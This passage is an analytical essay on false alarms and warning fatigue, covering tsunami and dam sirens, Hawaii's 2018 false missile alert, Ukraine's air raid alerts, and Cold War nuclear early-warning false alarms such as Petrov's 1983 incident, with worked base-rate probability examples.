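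The evacuation rates in the two surveys are well above the 3.8% reported for 2010, but much of the gap may come from how researchers counted evacuees. Only about 40% of Shingu's evacuees, or 7% of everyone surveyed, went to official evacuation sites. If the 2010 figure counted only people at official sites, 7% is the fairer comparison. The 2011 disaster also came between the two dates, so the rate could be higher in 2025 even if small waves reduce trust.

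In Hawaii, the waves reached 3 to 5.7 feet at four measured sites, in line with a forecast of 3 to 10 feet for exposed harbors. Businger wrote that the southern shores had no discernible tsunami, yet sirens sounded every hour across all of Oahu and traffic came to a standstill. He considered the forecasts accurate and blamed emergency officials for turning a regional forecast into a statewide alarm. He warned that the public could get used to the alarms and fail to respond to a larger tsunami. He proposed sounding sirens and ordering evacuations only in the zones at risk, and telling people sooner when the danger had decreased.

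Businger made his prediction in an opinion article, without data on how people would respond to the next warning. One reader objected that tsunamis can wrap around islands, and that bays can amplify them in ways buoys at sea can't predict. If so, some of the evacuations in the south were sensible precautions. Smaller zones could still spare many people an unnecessary trip, as smaller tornado warning areas have done. But residents would have to know which zone they were in, and most people in the earlier survey did not understand the siren.

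Another warning in Japan soon gave some indication of how people respond after a small wave. On December 8, 2025, a magnitude 7.5 earthquake struck off the northeastern coast. Reuters' *Japan lifts tsunami warning after 7.5-magnitude earthquake, at least 30 hurt* (2025) reports that waves of up to 3 meters were forecast and about 90,000 people were forced to evacuate. The largest wave was 70 centimeters high, at Kuji, which the July tsunami had also reached. In Adnkronos' *Quake-Hit Aomori Residents Worried over Aftershock Warning* (2025), a local welfare official said that people had evacuated quickly because of what happened in 2011 and in July. This is one man's impression, and this time a strong earthquake nearby gave people another reason to leave.

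### The dam sirens in Carnation

Residents of Carnation, Washington, had eight false alarms in four years, according to Nautilus. The farming town of just over 2,000 people lies downstream from a 200-foot dam that supplies water to Seattle. If the dam failed, a 30-foot wave could flood the town, and residents would have an hour at most to get out. In July 2020, sirens and a loudspeaker message announced that the dam had failed, and cars soon filled the roads. A crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident, as a state agency had done with Hawaii's missile alert in 2018.

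Nobody measured how many people left after each of these alarms, and the only evidence of how the alarms affected residents is their own accounts. One woman who had expected to die in 2020 told Nautilus that she no longer trusted the siren and would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The mayor said that when the alarm sounded he drove to the evacuation site and nobody else came, though he could see only that one site. But the director of the senior center said that the alarms had left her organization better prepared.

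Distrust is easier to justify after an accidental dam siren than after a small tsunami, because the siren provides no evidence of danger. Suppose a dam fails once in 10,000 years and its siren sounds by mistake twice a year. About one alarm in 20,000 will then be real. If people who stay through a real failure have a 50% chance of dying, and preventing a death is worth $10 million, ignoring an alarm costs each person $250 on average. For most people, a short drive uphill costs less than that, so leaving is still the better choice.

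If the dam really had failed, ten minutes of checking would use up a sixth of the time available to escape, and the roads had already jammed during the first false alarm. Checking first is still tempting when nearly every alarm is false, since a quick phone call may settle the matter.

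## Missile alerts to the public in Hawaii and Ukraine

The missile alert that Hawaii sent to its residents on January 13, 2018, was an accident, like the dam sirens in Carnation. No missile was on its way, and within three weeks investigators had publicly explained what went wrong. Ukraine's air raid alerts since the Russian invasion of February 2022, by contrast, have usually warned of a real threat, but almost everyone who hears one is unharmed, and another may sound the same day. Ukrainians could therefore stop responding even if they never thought an alert was a mistake, whereas people in Hawaii, if they stopped, would probably do so because a single mistake had made them distrust the alerts.

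### How a drill became a live alert

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had been practicing for a missile attack for months before the false alert. Each drill began with a mock call from the US military's Pacific Command and ended with a test message sent to a federal computer system but not to the public. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, reconstructed the events of the morning of the false alert for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates emergency alerts.

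The night supervisor decided to run an unannounced drill at the 8 a.m. shift change, because staff would find a real attack especially hard to handle then. The day supervisor thought only the departing shift would take part, so was not in the room to oversee the new one. The night supervisor then phoned the officers on duty and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", as the script required, but it also included a sentence meant for a real attack, "This is not a drill."

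The officer at the alert terminal later said he had heard "This is not a drill" but not "exercise", and believed the attack was real. He chose the live alert from a menu that listed live and test messages together. The software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", the same prompt it showed before a test. He clicked yes, and at 8:07 phones, televisions and radios across the state carried a warning of an incoming ballistic missile.

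Everyone else in the room knew it was a drill. The officer refused an interview, so Wiley could not judge whether he was telling the truth, but noted that he had correctly remembered the stray sentence. Oliveira (2018), a retired general, adds in his report for the state, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before.

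The remedy depends on whether the officer misunderstood the recording or clicked the wrong line. A clearer menu might prevent a wrong click, but it wouldn't stop someone who means to send the live alert. A second officer would probably have prevented either error. In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, the FCC's testimony to the Senate, McGinnis (2018) makes this point about the officer's mistaken belief. Asking a colleague takes seconds and adds evidence, so it can reduce false alarms with little risk of delaying a true one.

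Practice also created chances for error. Oliveira found that the agency had run the checklist successfully 26 times. In December, managers had told each shift to practice at least twice a week. If drills caused a false alert once every ten years, and a real attack, which always triggers an alert, came once a century, only one alert in 11 would be real. If adding a second officer cut false alerts to one a century, half of all alerts would be real. Residents who knew about the change would then have good reason to trust the next alert more than they should have trusted the first.

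### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The agency knew almost at once that it had alarmed the whole state, because the officer's own phone sounded. Wiley gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor that it is false |
| 8:12 | Staff cancel further transmission |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Facebook and Twitter |
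| 8:27 | Staff discuss how to send a second message to phones and broadcasters |
| 8:30 | Staff call FEMA, the federal emergency agency, about the type of message |
| 8:31 | An official logs in to write the correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sends it |

The officer who had sent the alert did not respond when told to cancel it, so a colleague took over his mouse and cancelled it. This stopped the alert from reaching more phones, but people who already had it received nothing new. The governor did not repost the agency's correction until 8:24 because, he said, he did not know his Twitter password. According to the University of Delaware, people had perhaps 20 minutes to act before a missile would arrive, so the correction reached most phones well after the expected impact.

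Most of the delay in sending a correction came before staff met to discuss a second message and after they logged in to write it. Oliveira partly blames a mistaken belief that the agency had to consult FEMA first, but the call to FEMA began 23 minutes after the alert, and FEMA agreed to the proposed message within 45 seconds. Staff had no prepared text and no procedure for a false alert. The checklist's last steps covered a missile that was going to miss Hawaii or had failed to arrive on time, but not one that had never existed. The agency's planning staff had already noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" message, and Oliveira concluded that writing one during the previous two months would have prevented the delay.

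The agency suspended missile drills, prepared a correction message, and began requiring two people for every test and real alert. It also asked its supplier to separate test messages from live ones more clearly. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* (2018) concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), the FCC's recommendations included written procedures for false alerts in every state and closer supervision of unannounced drills.

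Federal rules changed less. McGinnis told the Senate that the FCC had recently required states to update their emergency alert plans every year and file them in a database. The FCC then considered a standard system for reporting false alerts. It noted that its rules did not explicitly require state plans to include procedures for preventing or correcting false alerts.

### What people did during the alert

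In *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) surveyed people about how they had responded to the alert. According to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*, most looked for more information from news outlets, social media and people around them instead of taking shelter immediately. Disaster researchers call this milling. Some Hilo residents had done the same before the 1960 tsunami.

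People in Hawaii were milling, or seeking more information before acting, during the false alarm itself, before they had any reason to resent it. A researcher who saw the same behavior after several false alarms might easily attribute it to a cry-wolf effect. DeYoung and colleagues recruited their volunteers through social media and email, so the volunteers may have been unusually likely to look online.

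*Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* (Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, 2019), an analysis by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, compared original tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with those from the 38 minutes after it, 14,530 in all. Before the correction, people mainly tried to understand and confirm the alert, passed it on, or expressed fear. Afterward, some people blamed the agency, said people had not known how to shelter from a missile, or asked how anyone could trust the next alert.

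Murthy and colleagues identified "mistrust of authority" as a theme only in the second period, but this doesn't measure a loss of trust. People were unlikely to complain about a false alert before they knew it was false, and the researchers did not report how many tweets expressed each theme. They also selected tweets by words such as "missile" and "Hawaii", and did not state any limit on location. In one tweet they quote, the writer asks readers to "imagine waking up" to such an alert, which suggests the writer was not in Hawaii.

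### Whether Hawaii lost trust in alerts

Officials assumed that the false alert in Hawaii would do lasting damage to public trust. The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, said that false alerts "undermine public confidence" and make warnings less effective in real emergencies (MPR News, *Missile alert mistake feeds doubts about real emergency*, 2018). No study of the Hawaii alert can confirm this, because none measured trust both before and after it.

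DeYoung and colleagues surveyed people only after the false alert. Some respondents no longer trusted local government to handle emergencies, and respondents said they would be more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning. The false alert may have damaged trust in missile alerts in particular, but people may already have trusted tsunami warnings more, since tsunamis do strike Hawaii. The University of Hawaii also surveyed attitudes to the alert system, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Researchers to Use Hawaii Missile Alert Scare to Survey Social Media Trust* (2018), but it began about two months after the alert, too late to record what people had thought before.

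One study does have data from before the alert, but on anxiety. According to the University of California, Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*, Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver analyzed 1.2 million tweets by 14,830 people, from six weeks before the alert until 18 days after it. Anxiety in the tweets rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes until the correction, and some people remained more anxious than usual for at least two days. The Psychologist, a British magazine, reports that the increase lasted particularly among people who had seemed least anxious beforehand. Part of that pattern could be chance, since people whose tweets happened to be unusually calm in one period tend to seem less calm in the next.

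Lingering anxiety could make people respond faster to the next alert or avoid thinking about it. Breznitz's experiments can't show which, because he measured fear of a repeated threat, and Hawaii's residents received only one missile alert during the study. The traffic jams on Oahu during the 2025 tsunami suggest that many people still act on official warnings, but only another missile alert would show how they would respond to one.

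### Following phones through Ukraine's air raid alerts

Ukrainians have had far more alerts than people in Hawaii. USAGM, the US agency for international broadcasting, reported that more than 25,000 air raid sirens had sounded in Ukraine by the end of May 2023, or about 1,680 a month. If each siren covered one of about 25 regions, a region would have averaged about two a day.

In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used phone locations to study whether people kept responding to alerts. They took the times of 3,256 airstrike alerts between March and September 2022 from Air Alert, an app that two Ukrainian companies had developed with government support. A data company supplied anonymous positions from about 17 million phones, roughly 60% of those in the country. For each alert, the researchers compared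 how far phones in the area moved in each minute, from ten minutes before the alert to 30 minutes after.

Movement was steady before an alert and rose sharply after it. Residents could not know the exact minute when an alert would come, so the alert probably caused the sudden change. The increase was large from March to June but much smaller from July to September. The data do not show people's reasons for what they did.

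After cleaning, the researchers had about 500 million phone positions over nine months, or only about 29 per phone, so they had to compare partly different phones from one minute to the next. The Air Alert app did not collect positions, so it could not distort the data directly. But an alert may prompt people to open other apps that do, which could change the mix of phones in the sample just as the alert sounds.

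### Whether the decline was alert fatigue

People who no longer ran to a shelter might have found protection closer by, so Van Dijcke and colleagues first used the phones' altitude to check whether they were going underground. Phones moved downward after alerts in March and April, but this response had also almost disappeared by the summer.

The response may also have declined because people increasingly followed the "rule of two walls", which advises them to stay indoors with at least two walls between them and the outside. The researchers therefore looked separately at phones that stayed at least 100 meters from home and at phones that kept moving. The response declined in both groups much as it did overall, but this doesn't fully exclude the explanation. Someone in an office 2 kilometers from home can step into a corridor, and selecting phones that kept moving leaves out people who stopped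 to shelter. The government had publicized the rule by mid-March, but people could have relied on it more as they grew tired of sheltering in basements.

The third test directly addressed the cry-wolf effect. Van Dijcke and colleagues calculated how often recent alerts in each area had been false, meaning that no reported attack followed. If false alarms had caused the decline in response, it should have been smaller in areas with fewer of them. The decline was about the same in areas with low and high false-alarm rates, whether the researchers measured those rates over the previous three, seven or 14 days. Distrust caused by recent false alarms therefore doesn't seem to explain much of the decline.

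Even when alerts were accurate, people could have learned that they seldom meant danger to them personally. An alert could cover a whole region, so a missile that hit the regional capital made the alert correct even for a village 100 km away. The villagers might reasonably have seen it as another alert that didn't concern them. County tornado warnings in the United States raised the same problem.

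Van Dijcke and colleagues conclude that fatigue was the main cause of the decline. Their evidence is that the response fell further in places that had spent more time under alert during the previous three weeks. In March and April, such places had responded about as strongly as others. However, the researchers describe the additional fall as only "marginally greater" in their discussion. Recent exposure explains only part of the decline, since the response also fell a good deal in places with less time under alert.

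Long alerts also make sheltering more disruptive, so people can reasonably decide to do it less often. Half of the alerts lasted about an hour or more, and the longest, in Luhansk, lasted 183 days.

A rough estimate of the average risk suggests that many other decisions to ignore an alert were defensible too. The study's figures imply about 3,600 civilian casualties over the period, or about 1.1 per alert. If an average alert covered a million people, each person's chance of becoming a casualty was about one in 900,000. If every casualty was a death and sheltering removed the whole risk, going to a shelter was worth about $11, at the American value of $10 million for preventing a death. That is close enough to the value of an hour of someone's time that a sensible person could choose either way. The risk was much higher than average in some places.

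People responded more to alerts near the front line, where phones moved about twice as much after an alert as phones 275 km away. Van Dijcke and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly people felt the risk, because they compared phones within the same alert region, where they expected the chance of a bombing to be similar. But if attacks were more common near the front, people there were right to respond more.

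The response also rose by about 50% (or nearly doubled, according to the article's introduction) on days when the government had issued special nationwide warnings based on credible intelligence, such as around Independence Day. People who were too exhausted to respond, or who had stopped noticing alerts, should not have recovered so quickly, so people may have been saving their effort for alerts that seemed more serious. However, there were few such days, and several were public holidays or days of remembrance, when people's routines differ.

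The population may also have changed. If the most frightened people left the country or moved to safer regions, the average response would fall even if nobody became less cautious. The number of phones in the data followed United Nations figures on relocation, but this can't show whether the people who stayed were as cautious as those who left. Tracking the same phones from March to September would be a better test, if enough of them produced regular data.

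### Estimating the casualties

To estimate the alerts' effect, Van Dijcke and colleagues first calculated how casualties during alerts in the early months varied with people's movement. They then estimated how many more casualties there would have been if people had moved less, adjusting for changes in the fighting and weapons.

The researchers estimate that there would have been 1,617 more casualties if nobody had moved after the alerts, and 1,269 more if people had moved only as much as they did in the final months. These figures equal 45% and 35% of observed casualties. In one passage, the researchers describe these percentages as shares of potential casualties, which is a larger total because it also includes the casualties that the alerts prevented. As shares of that total, the figures are about 31% and 26%.

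The researchers also estimate that 8% to 15% of the roughly 3,600 observed casualties, or about 290 to 540 people, could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first.

The estimate depends on the assumption that movement prevented casualties. Heavy fighting could keep people indoors and also kill more of them, which would make movement look more protective than it was. If some people had switched to sheltering behind two walls, the fall in movement would exaggerate how much protection they had lost. And if people mostly stopped moving when they judged the danger low, each missed trip to a shelter led to fewer deaths than the early data imply. The figures are best read as a plausible size for the harm rather than a count of deaths caused by fatigue.

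### More local alerts

Van Dijcke and colleagues suggest adding messages that make the danger more vivid or credible. If people ignore alerts because most don't concern them, smaller alert areas might work better. Some alerts in the study already covered a single district or city rather than a whole region.

As with tornado warnings, issuing alerts for smaller areas would spare many people irrelevant ones. But missiles and drones can change course, so a district that officials leave out at first may get very little notice.

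Switching to district-level alerts would also help show why people had stopped responding. If residents had been ignoring alerts because most were irrelevant, they should respond more as soon as they understand that the new alerts apply to their own district. If they were worn out, their response should recover slowly as they spend fewer hours under alert. Comparing districts that switch early with similar districts that switch later would help distinguish these explanations, as long as the fighting did not change at the same time.

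## Nuclear early warning and operators who doubted the alarm

Millions of Ukrainians hear air raid alerts, but usually only a few officers and officials hear a nuclear attack alarm. Every such alarm so far has been false, so they have good reason to doubt the next one. Firing missiles in response to a false alarm would also start a nuclear war, whereas a family that shelters needlessly from an air raid loses an hour.

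### From launch to decision

Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the American warning system for the Senate and described it in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. Because the two kinds of sensor relied on different physical effects, something that triggered a false detection in one was unlikely to do so in the other.

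A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to arrive, and a submarine-launched one could take much less. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, knew that the president would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation.

Sensor data went to NORAD, a joint US and Canadian command inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and to the Pentagon's command center and its backup. These three posts also received data directly from the satellites and from the newer radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles, so their officers could check NORAD's analysis against the original readings.

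If a reading needed explaining, the duty officers held a missile display conference by telephone. A possible threat led to a threat assessment conference with more senior officers, and a persistent one would lead to a missile attack conference with the president. Hart and Goldwater give these counts:

| | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
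| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

That is about seven routine conferences a day and one possible threat every four days. Some of the routine conferences followed changes to the sensors rather than false alarms. But the satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, and natural sources of infrared light could look like one.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on June 6, 1980. A White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), puts the incident below that level, so the senators' count of four is probably right.

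Two of the four conferences are less well known. On October 3, 1979, a radar in Oregon registered part of an old rocket falling from orbit as a submarine-launched missile. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, took the call at four in the morning. In the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he recalls wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". On March 15, 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands for training, and one appeared to be on a path that could reach North America. These missiles were real, so a second sensor would only have confirmed the launch.

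### The simulated attack of November 1979

On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a mass Soviet missile attack. Software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's computers, and its data somehow passed into the live display. The usual explanation is that someone loaded a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

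Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that the test data showed the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and missiles. In a report to Carter attached to Odom (1979), *NORAD False Alarm*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false, but officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions within a minute. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the radars had detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on the display.

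Brown reported that officers had conclusively judged the warning false in under six minutes. An Air Force history page, *November 9, 1979*, gives eight minutes. Meanwhile, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

Accounts disagree about whether nuclear forces also went on alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had increased their readiness, and *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave NATO allies the same account. The State Department wanted to reassure the allies, who were about to decide on new American missiles in Europe. But Brown was writing a top secret report to the president, so his version is harder to dismiss as public relations.

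Brown found the episode reassuring overall because the safeguards had worked, but Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that officials' "complacency about handling them" disturbed him. Officials can draw false comfort from an alarm that ends well, much as residents can from a hurricane that spares their house.

### The failed chip of June 1980

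A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next serious alarm. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD had no display showing what it was sending.

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) combines several official accounts, which conflict in places, into a timeline for June 3:

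| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 a.m. | SAC's screen shows two submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2:27 | SAC orders bomber and tanker crews to their planes to start the engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected an attack |
| 2:31 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine missiles |
| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a display conference |
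| 2:49 | He raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The conference ends |

Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that personnel at every command post had recognized the error within minutes. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not fit a plausible attack, and they differed from post to post. Yet the incident lasted 32 minutes and reached the second-highest level of alarm.

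The senators wrote that the duty officer had called the higher-level conference to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* rejects this explanation as too generous and argues that officers kept following their checklists when their own sensor data should have been enough to rule out a threat.

The events of June 6 partly support this criticism. NORAD was running the same equipment to reproduce the error, and succeeded. SAC again sent its crews to start their engines, although everyone knew the system had produced false warnings three days earlier.

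The false alarm of June 3 did not stop SAC from acting on the next one. Its standing orders required a response to any sign of attack, the kind of binding rule that Manzey and colleagues recommend. Starting the engines was also a small step that SAC could reverse, so it made sense even on weak evidence. SAC later told its duty officers that under most conditions they should first compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data.

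Hart and Goldwater insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. In testimony four years later, GAO said that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true if GAO meant precautions such as launching aircraft, because an attack on the Soviet Union would have required many more decisions.

In the most famous story from these alarms, Odom woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom told him that other warning systems showed no launches. The story comes from Robert Gates, a former colleague who heard it from Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's 2012 collection dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to June 3, 1980. The hour and the number of missiles fit June better, but Gates's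 mention of exercise tapes fits November.

### How much a second sensor adds

Suppose the chance that an attack is under way on a given occasion is one in a million. A sensor detects 90% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one in 10,000 occasions without an attack. By the base-rate formula, the chance that its alarm is true is

0.0000009 / (0.0000009 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.9%

The first alarm raises the probability of an attack from one in a million to about 0.9%. If a second sensor of the same quality also sounds an alarm, the probability rises to about 99%. Each alarm is 9,000 times as likely during an attack as at other times (90% divided by 0.01%), so the second alarm raises the odds from about 0.009 to 1 to about 81 to 1.

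This calculation works only if the two sensors' false alarms are independent. Suppose one in every 100 false alarms comes from a fault that sets off both sensors. Two false alarms together are then about 100 times as common as they would be by coincidence, and the chance of a real attack falls from 99% to 45%. The table gives some other cases:

| What the officers see | Chance of a real attack |
|---|---|
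| One alarm | 0.9% |
| One alarm, while the second sensor is silent | 0.09% |
| Two alarms from independent sensors | 99% |
| Two alarms, with 1 in 100 false alarms shared | 45% |
| Two alarms, with 1 in 10 false alarms shared | 7% |
| One alarm in a crisis, when the prior chance is 1 in 10,000 | 47% |

In November 1979, three command posts saw an apparent attack on their screens, but all three displays depended on the same NORAD computer. It would have been a serious mistake to count them as three separate warnings. The direct feeds from the satellites and radars bypassed that computer and showed no attack, which was real evidence that there was none. But readings from the radars that tracked land-based missiles reached SAC only through NORAD, so SAC could not check those radars for the 2,020 missiles that appeared on June 3, 1980.

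The last row of the table shows why a crisis is dangerous even if the equipment works as well as usual. Officers who think an attack is 100 times more likely than normal should take a single alarm far more seriously. Even if the second sensor detects nothing, the chance of an attack is still about 8%. A crisis could also produce more false alarms, for example because both sides are moving forces and holding exercises.

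### Five missiles in September 1983

The Soviet Union was in a crisis when its satellites reported an American attack on September 26, 1983. The United States was about to put new missiles in Europe, and NATO was preparing an exercise that Soviet leaders feared could hide an invasion. In a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, made it the agency's main objective "not to miss" preparations for a nuclear strike.

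*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes the night Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded a bunker south of Moscow, where staff checked satellite warnings before forwarding them. Radars gave 15 minutes of warning, and the satellites had joined the system only that year to extend this to perhaps 30. Shortly after midnight, the system reported a missile launched from the United States, then four more.

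Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The satellite on duty viewed the American missile fields at a very low angle, through a great deal of air that normally absorbed infrared light reflected from the ground. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds over the base could have reflected the sunlight like mirrors, with little air above them to absorb it. The satellite's sensors would have registered the glare as missile exhaust, and glare from other clouds as further launches.

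RFE/RL presents this cause as an established finding and adds that software meant to filter out reflections had failed. Forden and colleagues call it a guess based on their own analysis. They support it by noting that the next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle, so that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

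Petrov reported that the alarm was false. He later said his main reason was that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. Physics Today adds that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar showed nothing unusual. Missiles from the United States would not have risen above the radar's horizon for about 15 minutes, so if he decided before then, the radar gave him almost no evidence that the alarm was false.

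The small number of missiles was better evidence that the alarm was false. Suppose the crisis had raised the prior chance of an attack to one in 10,000, so that an ordinary alarm had a 47% chance of being true. If only one real attack in 100 would have shown up as five missiles, while false alarms usually showed a few, the chance that this alarm was true falls to about 0.9%. The five reports also came from one satellite looking at one base, so they were not independent.

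But Petrov could have been wrong about how a war would start. Soviet planners feared a sudden strike on their leaders and command centers, and a few missiles might have been enough to begin one. He also had no data on what a real attack looked like, because there had never been one. He described to RFE/RL "a funny feeling in my gut".

### What Petrov's report could have set off

In popular accounts, Petrov kept the alarm from leading to a Soviet counterattack. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), for example, describes him as the man who may have saved the world. This assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles because of a satellite warning.

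Soviet forces probably would not have launched missiles in response to the alarm alone. Soviet planners had organized them to absorb an attack and retaliate with the missiles that survived. The planners were starting to make retaliation possible during an attack, but even then the forces would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centers would have assessed it. If all of them had believed it, the General Staff and political leaders could have issued a preliminary command that prepared the forces to retaliate.

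Russia's mission to the United Nations took a similar position in 2006, arguing in a press release that no single person could start or prevent a nuclear war. *Skepticism*, a page that reproduces the release, also presents the opposing view that the 1983 alarm was more dangerous than the release suggests. The Russian government had an interest in making its controls sound reliable, but the release is consistent with what historians know about Soviet plans.

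Forden and colleagues are more cautious, writing that it is unclear who could have authorized a launch at the time. Nobody knows what frightened leaders would have done if Petrov had confirmed the attack. A preliminary command would have removed one barrier to a launch, and American intelligence might have noticed the preparations. Petrov's report therefore probably reduced a real danger, but the evidence does not establish that he alone prevented a nuclear war.

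Much of the story depends on Petrov's own memory. Another Russian account confirms a serious satellite false alarm in 1983, although it gives the month as July. Interviews Petrov gave years later are the main source for his reasons, the pressure he felt and his treatment afterwards. He said his superiors first praised him and then reprimanded him over paperwork, and he believed the investigators wanted to blame him for flaws in a system the government had rushed into service.

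### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Its early flight looked to Russian radar operators like that of a missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin reportedly activated the briefcase that would let him authorize a nuclear launch. Within minutes, the rocket's path showed that it was not heading for Russia.

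As with the Soviet training launches of 1980, a second sensor would have confirmed that the rocket was real. The radar crews needed to know its purpose, which they could have learned from a message from Norway. Historians disagree about how close Russia came to a launch, but Russian leaders had strong reasons to doubt that this was an attack, because relations with the United States were fairly good and there was only one rocket.

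### The risks of doubting a real attack

Evacuating a coast protects people if the hurricane comes, but launching nuclear missiles doesn't stop those already on their way, so the usual argument for acting on doubtful warnings doesn't apply. Suppose that launching after a false alarm is ten times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack. Leaders should then launch only if the chance of an attack is above 10/11, or about 91%. Even in a crisis, one alarm doesn't bring the chance close to that level, and neither do two alarms if one in 100 false alarms appears on both sensors.

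One argument against doubting alarms is that a surprise attack becomes more attractive if an enemy believes officers will dismiss a warning until it is too late to respond. A country that waits can also lose its bombers, its land-based missiles and the leaders who would order a response. Officers have dismissed true warnings before. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft, and the officer who took their call told them not to worry because he was expecting American bombers.

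An enemy could also deliberately make operators distrust their warnings. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews on duty in June 1980 could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. But officers who learn to suspect that strange data are part of an attack may also become slower to dismiss a false alarm caused by a faulty chip.

A country can make it less risky for its leaders to wait for confirmation of an attack by ensuring that its forces could still retaliate after being hit. In the late 1970s, American planners added an option to launch while under attack. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, argued that this option weakened the safeguard of first confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. Critics of the policy want land-based missiles taken off high alert so that nobody can launch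 them within minutes of a false warning.

The Soviet Union later built a system called Perimeter, which would have let a few officers in a deep bunker order retaliation after nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with their leaders. This made it safer for leaders to wait before responding to an alarm, but it left an enormous decision to very few people and a good deal of automation.

Officers can also prepare for an attack they don't believe in, as SAC did when it started its engines. Such precautions keep forces safe without committing anyone to a launch, but the other side may see them as preparations for an attack. After the June 1980 alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert and set off a chain reaction. A US defense official could not promise that they wouldn't.

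### Why a record without attacks can't settle the question

Every alarm of nuclear attack so far has been false, so an officer who had dismissed them all without looking at the evidence would have the same perfect record as one who could reliably tell a true alarm from a false one. Only a real attack would distinguish the two officers, whereas Finley's critics could check his forecasts against real tornadoes.

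Simulated attacks could provide some of the missing evidence. A drill can show how much officers would doubt a real alarm only if they don't know it is a drill, but then it may cause an accident, as Hawaii's did in 2018. The attack that appeared on NORAD's screens in November 1979 was also a simulation. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site for $16 million, which made such accidents less likely but does not show how its officers would respond to a true alarm.

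The alarms of November 1979, June 3 and 6, 1980, September 1983 and January 1995 all ended without nuclear war, but this is little evidence of how dangerous they were. If each had a 10% chance of causing a nuclear war, there would still have been a 59% chance that all five ended safely. A major nuclear war might also have left few historians alive, so people who can study the record are likely to find that every alarm ended without one.

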